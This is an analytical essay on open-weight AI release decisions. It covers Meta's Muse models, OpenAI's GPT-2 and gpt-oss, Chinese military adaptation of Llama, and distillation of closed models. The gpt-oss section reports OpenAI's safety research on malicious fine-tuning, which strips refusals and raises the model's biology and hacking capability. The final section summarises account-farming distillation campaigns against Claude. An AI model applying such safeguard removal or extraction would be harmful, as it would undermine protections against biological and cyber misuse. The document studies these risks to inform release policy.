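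He complained that foreign laboratories have an advantage in open models because American ones must comply with many additional restrictions on training data. He did not name the restrictions, and PPC Land noted that the word "copyright" does not appear in the essay. He also wanted the law to protect distillation, on the principle that anyone may learn from what they can observe. He opposed restricting access to foreign open models, arguing that this would leave Americans with worse tools and that the aim should be to make American open models the best.

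Each of these policies would help Meta. PPC Land noted that chip controls constrain its competitors while leaving its own supply intact. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark, and Patience saw a direct commercial interest in keeping distillation free of legal trouble. That interest is larger if, as Bloomberg reported, Meta's team used three open-weight models, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, in training Avocado. Zuckerberg may still be right about policy, but his support for open models is weak evidence of what he would advise if Meta stood to lose by it.

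As a concession to people who worry about early release, he proposed that developers give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, along with engineers who could help repair vulnerable systems before the public got the finished model. He also allowed that the government might need a period of advantage with the most advanced systems. He accepted that a new capability can be dangerous at first, and disagreed mainly about whether a fixed review should delay the release. He was less worried about biological weapons because, he wrote, harmful compounds have been within reach of bad actors for decades and have seldom caused a major problem. He thought governments should concentrate on controlling physical materials and Meta should change course if harmful examples begin to appear. Wang described a different standard, under which warning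 signs in testing were enough to keep a model closed.

Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has tried to destroy Meta's advertising model, called the essay ridiculous and self-serving but agreed that open-source AI was vital for keeping power out of the hands of a few rich men. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, thought that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that it wanted to reassure investors. Meta's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $8.55 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $784 million a year later, as the company spent heavily on data centres.

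Publishing weights brings in no money directly, but it could still help Meta. Chinese developers had taken a large share of open-model downloads while Llama stalled, Patience noted, and a good American alternative might win developers back. Meta also doesn't pay to serve requests that customers run on their own hardware. Open weights let Meta reach computers where an assistant can open files and read calendars. Apple and Google reserve those abilities for their own software on phones, so Meta's old grievance against Apple still gives it a reason to publish.

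### How Meta cleared Muse Spark Open

Meta has a set of rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. It called them the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April and now calls them the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Frameworks of this kind name the most severe dangers, set thresholds for them and require the developer to test a model against those thresholds before release.

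Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because users would run it without the controls on Meta's own service. It then tested the model for the most severe risks. In its 15 October announcement, Meta said the model had strong safeguards in every risk category it measured and had met the framework's thresholds for release. The company published detailed results in a separate model card, but released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised for later.

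Extra safety training is a weak defence for a published model because fine-tuning can remove it. Tests of what the model can do without its safeguards would be more informative, but Meta's announcement includes no such results. Meta would have had a much stronger reason to publish Muse Spark Open if the model had lacked dangerous knowledge to begin with, perhaps because Meta had filtered it out of the training data, but Meta doesn't claim this in the announcement either.

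It also doesn't explain what had changed since the spring. Wang had said that biological and other risks made the first Muse Spark unsuitable for open release, but six months after its launch Meta published the weights of a later version. Better safeguards or tests might account for this. So might the progress of other open models, because a release adds less danger when people can already download something as capable. According to Arab48, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding test in Meta's own comparison and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, although Meta's model did better at choosing and using tools. Coding scores are weak evidence about biological risk, however, and Meta did not publicly base its decision on what rivals had released.

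Zuckerberg announced in August that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. Because he controls the company, this gives up some of his authority. He invited other developers to do the same. Patience suspects that the arrangement is meant to reassure business customers, who had watched Meta change its policy twice in six months. The October announcement does not mention the board. Unless the directors publish their criteria or reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether they would ever refuse a release that Zuckerberg wanted.

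The timing of the release closely fits the commercial explanation. Muse Spark 1.2 went on sale on 5 August, and Meta published its weights 71 days later, slightly longer than the two-month lead that Zuckerberg considers very valuable. Three days before publishing the weights, Meta had also announced a better product to sell.

### Why Muse Wonder stays closed

That better product was Muse Wonder, which Meta announced on 12 October in two versions, Wonder and the stronger Wonder Full. Zuckerberg called it a much larger class of model that "brings us to the frontier", according to NewsBricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026). Independent scores from Artificial Analysis supported his claim. Wonder Full scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53, according to Free Press Journal's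 *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. The ordinary Wonder model scored 52.

Meta charges developers $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Wonder, the same as Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5. Wonder Full isn't available through a public API, only through a subscription to Meta's programming tool, reportedly at $50 or $200 a month. This arrangement makes it harder for rivals to collect the model's answers in bulk and distil them. Meta's shares rose about 4 percent on the afternoon of the launch. KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* described subscriptions as a possible way for the company to earn back its spending on AI.

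Meta says that Wonder has its strongest safeguards yet against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber misuse, and that the model can still help defenders. Publishing a more capable model is riskier, so caution may be partly why Meta keeps Wonder closed. But Meta would have good reason to keep it closed even if it were harmless, because free weights would let hosting companies undercut a product that Meta has only just begun to sell.

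Llama 3.1 and Wonder Full both came close to the best closed model of their time, but Meta published Llama 3.1 and withheld Wonder Full. How close Meta was to the best closed model therefore cannot explain the difference. Meta sold no access to Llama 3.1 and now sells access to Wonder. The danger had probably changed as well, if Wang is right about what his team saw in testing. Because the business and the danger changed in the same two years, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

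Meta's later decision on Wonder's weights should be more revealing. Patience wrote in August that the board's real test would come when a frontier-class model was a candidate for release. On 10 November, LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* (2026) still listed only Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open as open-weight Muse models. If Meta publishes Wonder's weights soon after it has a stronger model to sell, as it did with Muse Spark 1.2, the commercial explanation will look stronger. If it keeps them closed after Wonder has stopped earning much, and rivals have not yet published anything as capable, safety will be the more plausible reason.

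## How did OpenAI decide that gpt-oss was safe to publish?

In February 2019, four years before Meta released Llama 1, OpenAI first had to decide whether a language model was too dangerous to publish. The model, GPT-2, could write realistic paragraphs of text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news. It published a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the largest, which had about 1.5 billion. It then released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that staging the release left time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

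While OpenAI waited, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small size of the last gain as a reason to publish. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although a partner institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Withholding the model also offered less and less protection, since by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

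OpenAI then published no language-model weights for almost six years. It released other kinds of models, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, but sold access to GPT-3, GPT-4 and their successors through its own services.

In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that an open-weight model could come close to OpenAI's best. On January 31 a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he would consider releasing weights. He answered that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was not the company's highest priority, Vice reported. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only part of the reason for the shift. Business customers wanted models they could inspect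 and adapt, and OpenAI found it harder to justify keeping everything closed as its lead shrank.

### The case for American models

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and made a mainly political case for it in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). It argued that the country whose models people use most will set the standards that others follow, and called such models a form of soft power. It wanted "swing states", countries that might choose either side, to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI", and promised AI infrastructure on "democratic rails". The post never names China, but every open-weight model that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss in its safety tests was Chinese.

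OpenAI repeated familiar arguments, including Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux and the value of keeping data on users' own machines. It also said the release matched the White House's new AI Action Plan, which favoured open weights.

The soft-power argument is hard to test, and OpenAI offered no evidence that a government's choice of model affects its politics. A government can download gpt-oss and retrain it to give whatever answers it prefers. Perplexity, an American company, had already retrained DeepSeek R1 to remove its Chinese censorship and published the result. OpenAI's argument is stronger as a claim about business, because engineers who build around an American model are more likely to buy American services later, and OpenAI sells such services. It also planned to offer gpt-oss to governments through OpenAI for Countries, its programme for helping them build AI infrastructure.

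### Training the model to do harm

Developers had usually judged a model's safety by testing the version they were about to release, mainly by counting how often it refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI objected that determined attackers would change the model before using it. Before the release of gpt-oss, they trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They called this method malicious fine-tuning and did not release the resulting models.

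OpenAI's team considered an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing power, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The last assumption is reasonable for this purpose, because anyone who could build such a model would gain little from downloading gpt-oss. The team also used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match, so that the result would be closer to an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

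After a stage of training to remove refusals, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on general science questions. OpenAI also gave one copy extra training in biology and web searching, and another in hacking exercises.

OpenAI judged the results by its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Meta's scaling framework. A model is High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology that July. It compared gpt-oss mainly with o3, an earlier closed model that it had placed below High in both biology and cybersecurity. The framework also covers AI that improves itself, but OpenAI did not fine-tune for this because gpt-oss was far from High and extra training seemed unlikely to close the gap.

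### The biology results

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The expert scores below come partly from the OpenAI model card.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | multiple-choice answers that mostly only specialists know | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | between the two | 1 point above | level with Kimi K2 |
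| ProtocolQA | mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below | below | clearly above all three |
| Gryphon Free Response | long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | above | below | no clear difference |

The model answered written questions well but was poor at working out why an experiment had failed. That is reassuring, because a novice with a model and no supervisor would need help finding out what went wrong. However, a written test can't measure whether someone has the manual skill to do the work.

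SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

The study also cast doubt on one of OpenAI's safeguards. The company had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. But gpt-oss did about as well on the biology tests as OpenAI's closed o4-mini model, which had not had the same cut, so halving the material seems to have made little difference. Thorough filtering may still work much better, since a model can learn a good deal from the half that remains. Wallace and colleagues found the result somewhat reassuring, because it may also mean that attackers would gain little by putting the missing biology back.

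### The cybersecurity results

To train and test the model's hacking ability, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 of these, mostly at school and college level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The fine-tuned model scored three points below o3 on the professional set, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

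They also tested it on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them without help, though Wallace and colleagues expected that a human professional could complete all five.

Fine-tuning improved the model less at hacking than at biology because the original model had never refused the hacking exercises and web access seldom helped it. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. A better general model would probably have fewer of these problems.

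Attackers can also keep trying, and the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. Someone searching published code for flaws in private could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network probably could not, because hundreds of failures would attract attention.

### The two comparisons behind the decision

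OpenAI said it based the decision on whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that the answer to both questions was no. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High.

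OpenAI needed both answers because either one alone could miss a problem. The High threshold concerns the danger of the model itself, so a model could stay below it and still give the public a new ability if nothing comparable was available. Comparison with existing open models measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible, so a model could add almost nothing and still be dangerous because the existing models were dangerous too.

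The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thought this was the right rule for anyone determined to publish weights, provided that a different answer would have stopped the release. OpenAI published no commitment to stop it in that case. The High threshold probably could have stopped the release, because the framework requires strong safeguards on models that reach it, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. OpenAI had no similar rule for the comparison with other open models. Wallace and colleagues wrote only that their results "contributed to" the decision.

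### Was the model really below High?

OpenAI asked the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Among other changes, it added training data closer to ProtocolQA, whose earlier version had made models look better than they were, and built a new test from laboratory procedures that were not available online.

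METR (2025) remained dissatisfied that OpenAI has never published what a model must score to count as High. OpenAI first told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" and later that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it would not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore check how well gpt-oss did on each test, but not whether those scores should count as High.

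The missing thresholds matter because the result was fairly close. METR noted that o3, the model used for comparison, had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. One reviewer had recommended dropping ProtocolQA as an imperfect measure of real-world risk, but OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests missed. OpenAI then added TroubleshootingBench, where o3 also fell short of the expert score. The judgement that gpt-oss was below High in biology depends heavily on these two tests, which measure the same skill of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

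METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, and says its conclusions did not change.

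OpenAI's choice of attacker is also open to question. METR pointed out that OpenAI had excluded a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate purposes and then publishes the improved weights. The start-up would have more money and expertise than the attacker in the study, and criminals could download the result without paying for the retraining. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave such assumptions vague and should specify an attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing. Wallace and colleagues were clearer than most about skill and money but set no limit on how long their attacker could work.

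Even a well-designed test can miss what more skilled or better-equipped people could do with a model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training dataset was small and that they had given the model only basic tools. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Krueger's point is a good reason to leave a margin of error, but taken literally it would rule out publishing any model.

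Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests. According to thezvi, he estimated about a 25 percent chance that people would later conclude gpt-oss had been High, but still thought that releasing it made the world safer on balance. His estimate seems fair. The tests make High unlikely, but a one-in-four chance of having missed it is large for a decision that nobody can reverse.

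### How much did other open models already offer?

OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little depended on which models rivals had published, and rivals published more while the tests were under way. OpenAI first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed. Then Alibaba published Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot AI published Kimi K2. OpenAI found that both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on the biology tests, so gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance if OpenAI had made its decision a few weeks earlier.

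The fine-tuned model still led in some areas. Wallace and colleagues wrote that it was generally more capable than the open models, and that the release might add a little new biological capability. thezvi saw a potentially substantial jump in one of OpenAI's charts. OpenAI did not say how large an advance it would have considered significant, so readers can accept the scores and still disagree about the conclusion.

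This lead was probably somewhat smaller than measured, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the Chinese ones, and it tested most of the Chinese models without web access. Attackers could fine-tune those models and give them web access too. Test scores also leave out the cost of running a model, which weakens OpenAI's conclusion. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b runs on a single data-centre graphics card, so a criminal group that could not afford to run Kimi K2 might be able to afford gpt-oss-120b.

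A more serious objection is that small increases add up if every developer reasons this way. Suppose each new model scores three points above the best open model on some dangerous skill, and its developer calls three points insignificant. Each release becomes the baseline for the next, so after ten releases the public has a model 30 points more capable, although no single developer took a significant step. thezvi made this point about gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues warned in their own study that a series of releases could push open models to High or beyond without any clear jump.

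There was a hint of this in 2019, when OpenAI compared the full GPT-2 model with the second-largest version, which it had published three months earlier. The gain in credibility looked small, at 0.19 points, but the gain over the 355-million-parameter version was 0.84 points.

A fixed threshold prevents a gradual increase in risk, because a developer that refuses to publish any model at the High level cannot reach that level by small steps. But this works only if the threshold does not change and every leading developer observes it. If one company publishes a High model, the others can argue that theirs add no risk, and withholding them would then protect the public very little. thezvi conceded that once someone else has created a danger, matching it does not make things much worse. He added that a stricter rule, under which no release may exceed the best open model, would have to be a norm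 among all developers. OpenAI could not have created that norm just by withholding gpt-oss while three Chinese companies were publishing models of similar ability.

The two comparisons also leave out what a rival developer might learn from the weights, which thezvi considered the main drawback of the release. The models show their full reasoning in plain text, which makes them useful for distillation, and he expected Chinese laboratories to use them to copy OpenAI's methods. This matters for the political case for the release, because weights meant to draw countries away from Chinese models may also improve those models.

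OpenAI tested gpt-oss more thoroughly than other developers had tested their open models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for fine-tuning the model, seeking outside advice and disclosing which recommendations it had rejected. He also complained that it had dropped an earlier promise to test all its frontier models this rigorously.

### What OpenAI keeps closed

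OpenAI does not necessarily publish a model that passes both comparisons. It had placed o3 below High in biology and cybersecurity, yet o3 stayed closed when gpt-oss came out. This may be because o3 was better than any open model and so would have failed the comparison with them. That explanation is weaker now, because by the spring of 2026 Kimi K2.6, an open model, had a higher score on Epoch's index than GPT-5, which was better than o3. OpenAI still has not published o3's weights.

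Commercial interest explains this better. OpenAI was already selling stronger models than gpt-oss and was about to launch GPT-5, so the free model threatened little of its income. OpenAI seems to have chosen what to publish for business reasons, within limits set by its safety tests.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. It was the first OpenAI model to be rated that high. Two days later the company began offering Astra to selected organisations. The version for the general public refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

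Publishing the weights would end these limits, because others could then remove Astra's refusals, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. But the company also has a commercial reason to keep its flagship closed, as Meta does with Muse Wonder.

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that if AI kept improving at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High threshold. Developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for particular tasks. They also called for investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks, which would help no matter which company published the weights.

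## Have rival states gained from American weights, and would withholding them have changed much?

Researchers at Chinese military institutes and arms companies have adapted Meta's Llama models, but nobody outside China has shown that any of the results went into service. Withholding the weights would probably have delayed such users by a few months in 2023 and 2024. It would have delayed them hardly at all in October 2026, because Chinese developers had by then published models about as good. That estimate could change if American efforts to slow those developers succeed.

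### ChatBIT

The best-documented case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence that six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. Some worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and others at two civilian universities. The paper drew little notice abroad until 1 November, when Reuters reported it in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024).

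Accounts differ on which Llama model the ChatBIT researchers started from. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B (13 billion parameters) but give its release date as February 2023, which is when Llama 1 came out. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) also names Llama 2, while another edition of the Reuters report has only "Llama 13B". Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, mentions Llama 2 but describes a model that Meta introduced in early 2023 and trained on one trillion tokens, which fits Llama 1. The base was therefore probably Llama 1, which Meta had restricted to approved researchers before it leaked. If so, ChatBIT is an example of a restricted release failing, and is weaker evidence about Meta's later decision to publish openly.

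The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could answer questions, process intelligence and support operational decisions. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that this was a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is misleading because Llama had already learned language from a trillion tokens, and fine-tuning only has to adapt it. A hundred thousand examples are enough to teach a model military vocabulary and a style of answer, but probably too few to make it a good analyst.

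The paper claimed that ChatBIT outperformed Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogue should beat a general chatbot on such a test, whether or not its answers are more useful. Reuters described the models that ChatBIT beat as roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. That figure comes from Vicuna's developers, who had asked GPT-4 to grade the answers. In one example that Cheung reports, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not.

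The evidence of deployment is weaker still. The researchers did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service, Reuters could not confirm what it could do, and China's defence ministry did not reply to questions. The paper listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore later. Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, writes that such work is already improving China's defences, but a paper reporting test scores cannot support that claim. However, armies seldom disclose details of the systems they rely on, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that ChatBIT was not deployed.

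### Other Chinese work on Llama

Cheung found similar work at two state-owned arms companies. Researchers at AVIC, which builds military aircraft, had Llama 2 choose a general strategy for jamming enemy radar while smaller programs made split-second adjustments. In a simulation, this raised the jamming success score by about 25 to 31 percent. A team at NORINCO, which makes weapons for land forces and is under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Police researchers proposed using Llama to summarise incident reports and rank emergencies. Cheung puts the policing and radar work under a heading that calls the models "deployed", but he describes studies and simulations.

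Civilian companies have used Llama too. The start-up 01.AI adopted Llama's architecture for its Yi models in 2023 but said it trained the weights itself, so it gained a tested design but not a finished model. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers, two built from Llama models and four from Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek thus used American weights as a starting point, but the new ability came from R1, and Americans could download the resulting models.

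### Meta's reply

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. Pomfret and Pang noted that the company has few ways to enforce that policy on a model anyone can download.

On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta allowed US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors to use Llama. The licence's ban on military use, which Fortune (2024) noted at the time, had restricted American contractors, who complied with it, but had not stopped the PLA.

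The US military benefits from open weights because it can run the models on its own computers and hire any competent firm to retrain them when circumstances change. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* compares weights with the technical data needed to repair an aircraft. The US Army turned down a helicopter bid $3.6 billion below the winner's because the bidder did not fully meet its requirements for open designs. But Meta could have given its weights to American agencies under a private agreement, so these benefits are a better argument for sharing weights with the Pentagon than for publishing them.

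Members of Congress have also pressed Meta over China. On 9 April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. She said the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other new technologies from 2015 onwards, while trying to enter the Chinese market. She linked those briefings directly to the Chinese military's use of Llama, and said Llama had also contributed to advances such as DeepSeek's. Meta called her testimony divorced from reality and full of false claims, and said it does not operate its services in China.

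Wynn-Williams could speak from experience about Meta's dealings with Beijing, but she left in 2017, more than five years before Llama 1. Those dealings aren't needed to explain the known Chinese uses of Llama, since the researchers could download the weights. Her testimony bears on whether Meta's executives were candid about China, but it adds little to the evidence on what China gained from the weights.

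### Counting the months

A rival state gains the time between the release of a model's weights and the date when it could otherwise have built, bought or downloaded something as good. If it already had an equivalent, it gains no time.

Without Llama, the ChatBIT team would not have had to wait long for an alternative. In July 2023, less than five months after Llama 1 came out, the Chinese start-up Baichuan published its own 13-billion-parameter model. The team could have used it nearly a year before the ChatBIT paper appeared. Baichuan's model was also better suited to the job, because Llama's training text contained little Chinese, which Cheung says PLA researchers complained about.

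Llama 3.1 405B is the more serious case, since it nearly matched the best closed model of its time. Meta released it on 23 July 2024. DeepSeek-V3, which beat it on most of DeepSeek's own tests, followed 156 days later, on 26 December. Alibaba claimed that its Qwen2.5-72B, released on 19 September, was competitive with the much larger Llama model. If that is right, the gap was 58 days. Meta's release therefore gave Chinese users a model of this quality between two and five months before a Chinese company released one.

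That range could be too low. Meta also published a long technical paper on how it trained Llama 3.1, and if Chinese developers learned from it, their own models would have come later without it. DeepSeek had already published a model with a quite different design from Llama's in May 2024, so it probably relied little on Meta's work. The range could also be too high for the Chinese state, which can presumably access domestic models that their makers keep closed.

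Rivals gained much less from Muse Spark Open, which Meta published on 15 October 2026, 80 days after Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best closed American model. The closed version of Meta's model also scored 57 in August. K3 was worse at using tools in Meta's own comparison, so a Chinese laboratory may have gained something from Meta's model in that one skill.

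K3 is much harder to run, however. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips, whereas two desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open. Needing that much hardware is an obstacle for a small group but hardly for an army. Z.ai's models were also much closer to Meta's in size. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* gives 750 billion parameters for the model underneath its GLM-5.4.

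### A model of withholding

Estimates of how many months withholding weights would delay a rival state leave out the effect on other users. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) also considers people who would use the same model for protection, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software. He argues that a state agency can steal weights, distil a closed model or use a foreign one, while a small defender often cannot. Withholding may therefore delay the defenders longer than the state.

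Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of obtaining an adequate substitute. If a group's yearly rate is λ, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). A release gives the group the model at once, so the capability the release adds after t years is the model's usefulness to that group multiplied by this chance.

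His illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year:

adversaries still without a substitute: e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39

defenders still without a substitute: e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50

If the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, its release adds more to the defenders. The result reverses when defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With substitution rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, a release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries.

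The same formula applies to the months counted above. If the Chinese state would have waited five months on average for an equal of Llama 3.1, the rate is 12/5, or 2.4 a year. The chance that it would still have lacked an equivalent is then 55 percent three months after the release and about 9 percent after a year. Someone who thinks a short lead matters, as Zuckerberg does when he calls two months extremely valuable, should therefore find the loss from Llama 3.1 considerable.

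Commey then compares the benefits minus harms over time of keeping the model closed, giving selected defenders early access before publishing, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with almost none. He counts ordinary benefits, the military or criminal gap between attackers and defenders, casual misuse, and a one-time penalty because nobody can recall the weights. With his starting numbers, early access for defenders followed by publication ranks slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards, and closed access ranks third. Early access helps only if the defenders finish protecting themselves before the adversary finds a substitute. When defenders take two years on average and the adversary three months, a one-year head start works about 11 percent of the time.

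If a rival already has an equal model, its capability is the same whether or not the American developer publishes. Publishing is then better if the gains to defenders and ordinary users outweigh the extra casual misuse and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights. This situation fits Muse Spark Open fairly well, at least where the rival is China.

Commey's model can't show which policy is best in practice, because he chose its numbers for illustration. Publication with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6 percent of the 2,048 combinations he ran, and closed access was best in 18.3 percent. When he allowed the numbers to vary more widely, the two shares were almost equal, at 33.4 and 32.3 percent. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long a capable adversary needs to find a substitute.

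A more basic problem is that Commey's model assumes each group finds its substitute independently. In 2026 the most likely substitute for an American open model was a Chinese one that anyone could download, and a public release reaches the PLA and a volunteer programmer on the same day. This removes most of the support for the claim that adversaries find substitutes first. Commey acknowledges that his equations rule out such shared events.

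Like OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the model leaves out what a rival laboratory might learn from the weights. It also fits military competition less well than cybersecurity, because the Pentagon can get Meta's models even if Meta does not publish them. Most of the defenders who would lose access if the weights were withheld are therefore not the ones who matter against the PLA.

### Would rivals have stolen the weights?

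Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that China could steal closed American models anyway. Commey's model includes theft as one of the ways an adversary could find a substitute, but does not quantify it separately. No theft had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, but that proves little, because a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet.

Theft would make withholding pointless only if it were both very likely and quick. If a state has an even chance of stealing a model within a year, withholding still keeps the model from it for that year half the time. The thief would also have to succeed again with each new model, while developers improved their security. Even a successful theft normally gives the weights to one state, whereas publication gives them to every state.

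Llama 1's leak, sometimes cited as evidence that weights always get out, happened after Meta had sent the model to many outside researchers, any of whom could copy it. That is very different from keeping the file on guarded machines. William Hannas of Georgetown University told Reuters he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar" because Chinese and American scientists collaborate so closely. Such collaboration spreads methods and ideas without handing over the weights of a particular model.

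### Distilling closed models instead

Distillation is a better-documented route. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic says it identified the developer |
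|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions | account data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision | account data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use | account data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

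According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from resellers that run thousands of accounts and replace each one Anthropic closes. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it already had, which gave the developer examples of reasoning to train on. Others had Claude grade answers to guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

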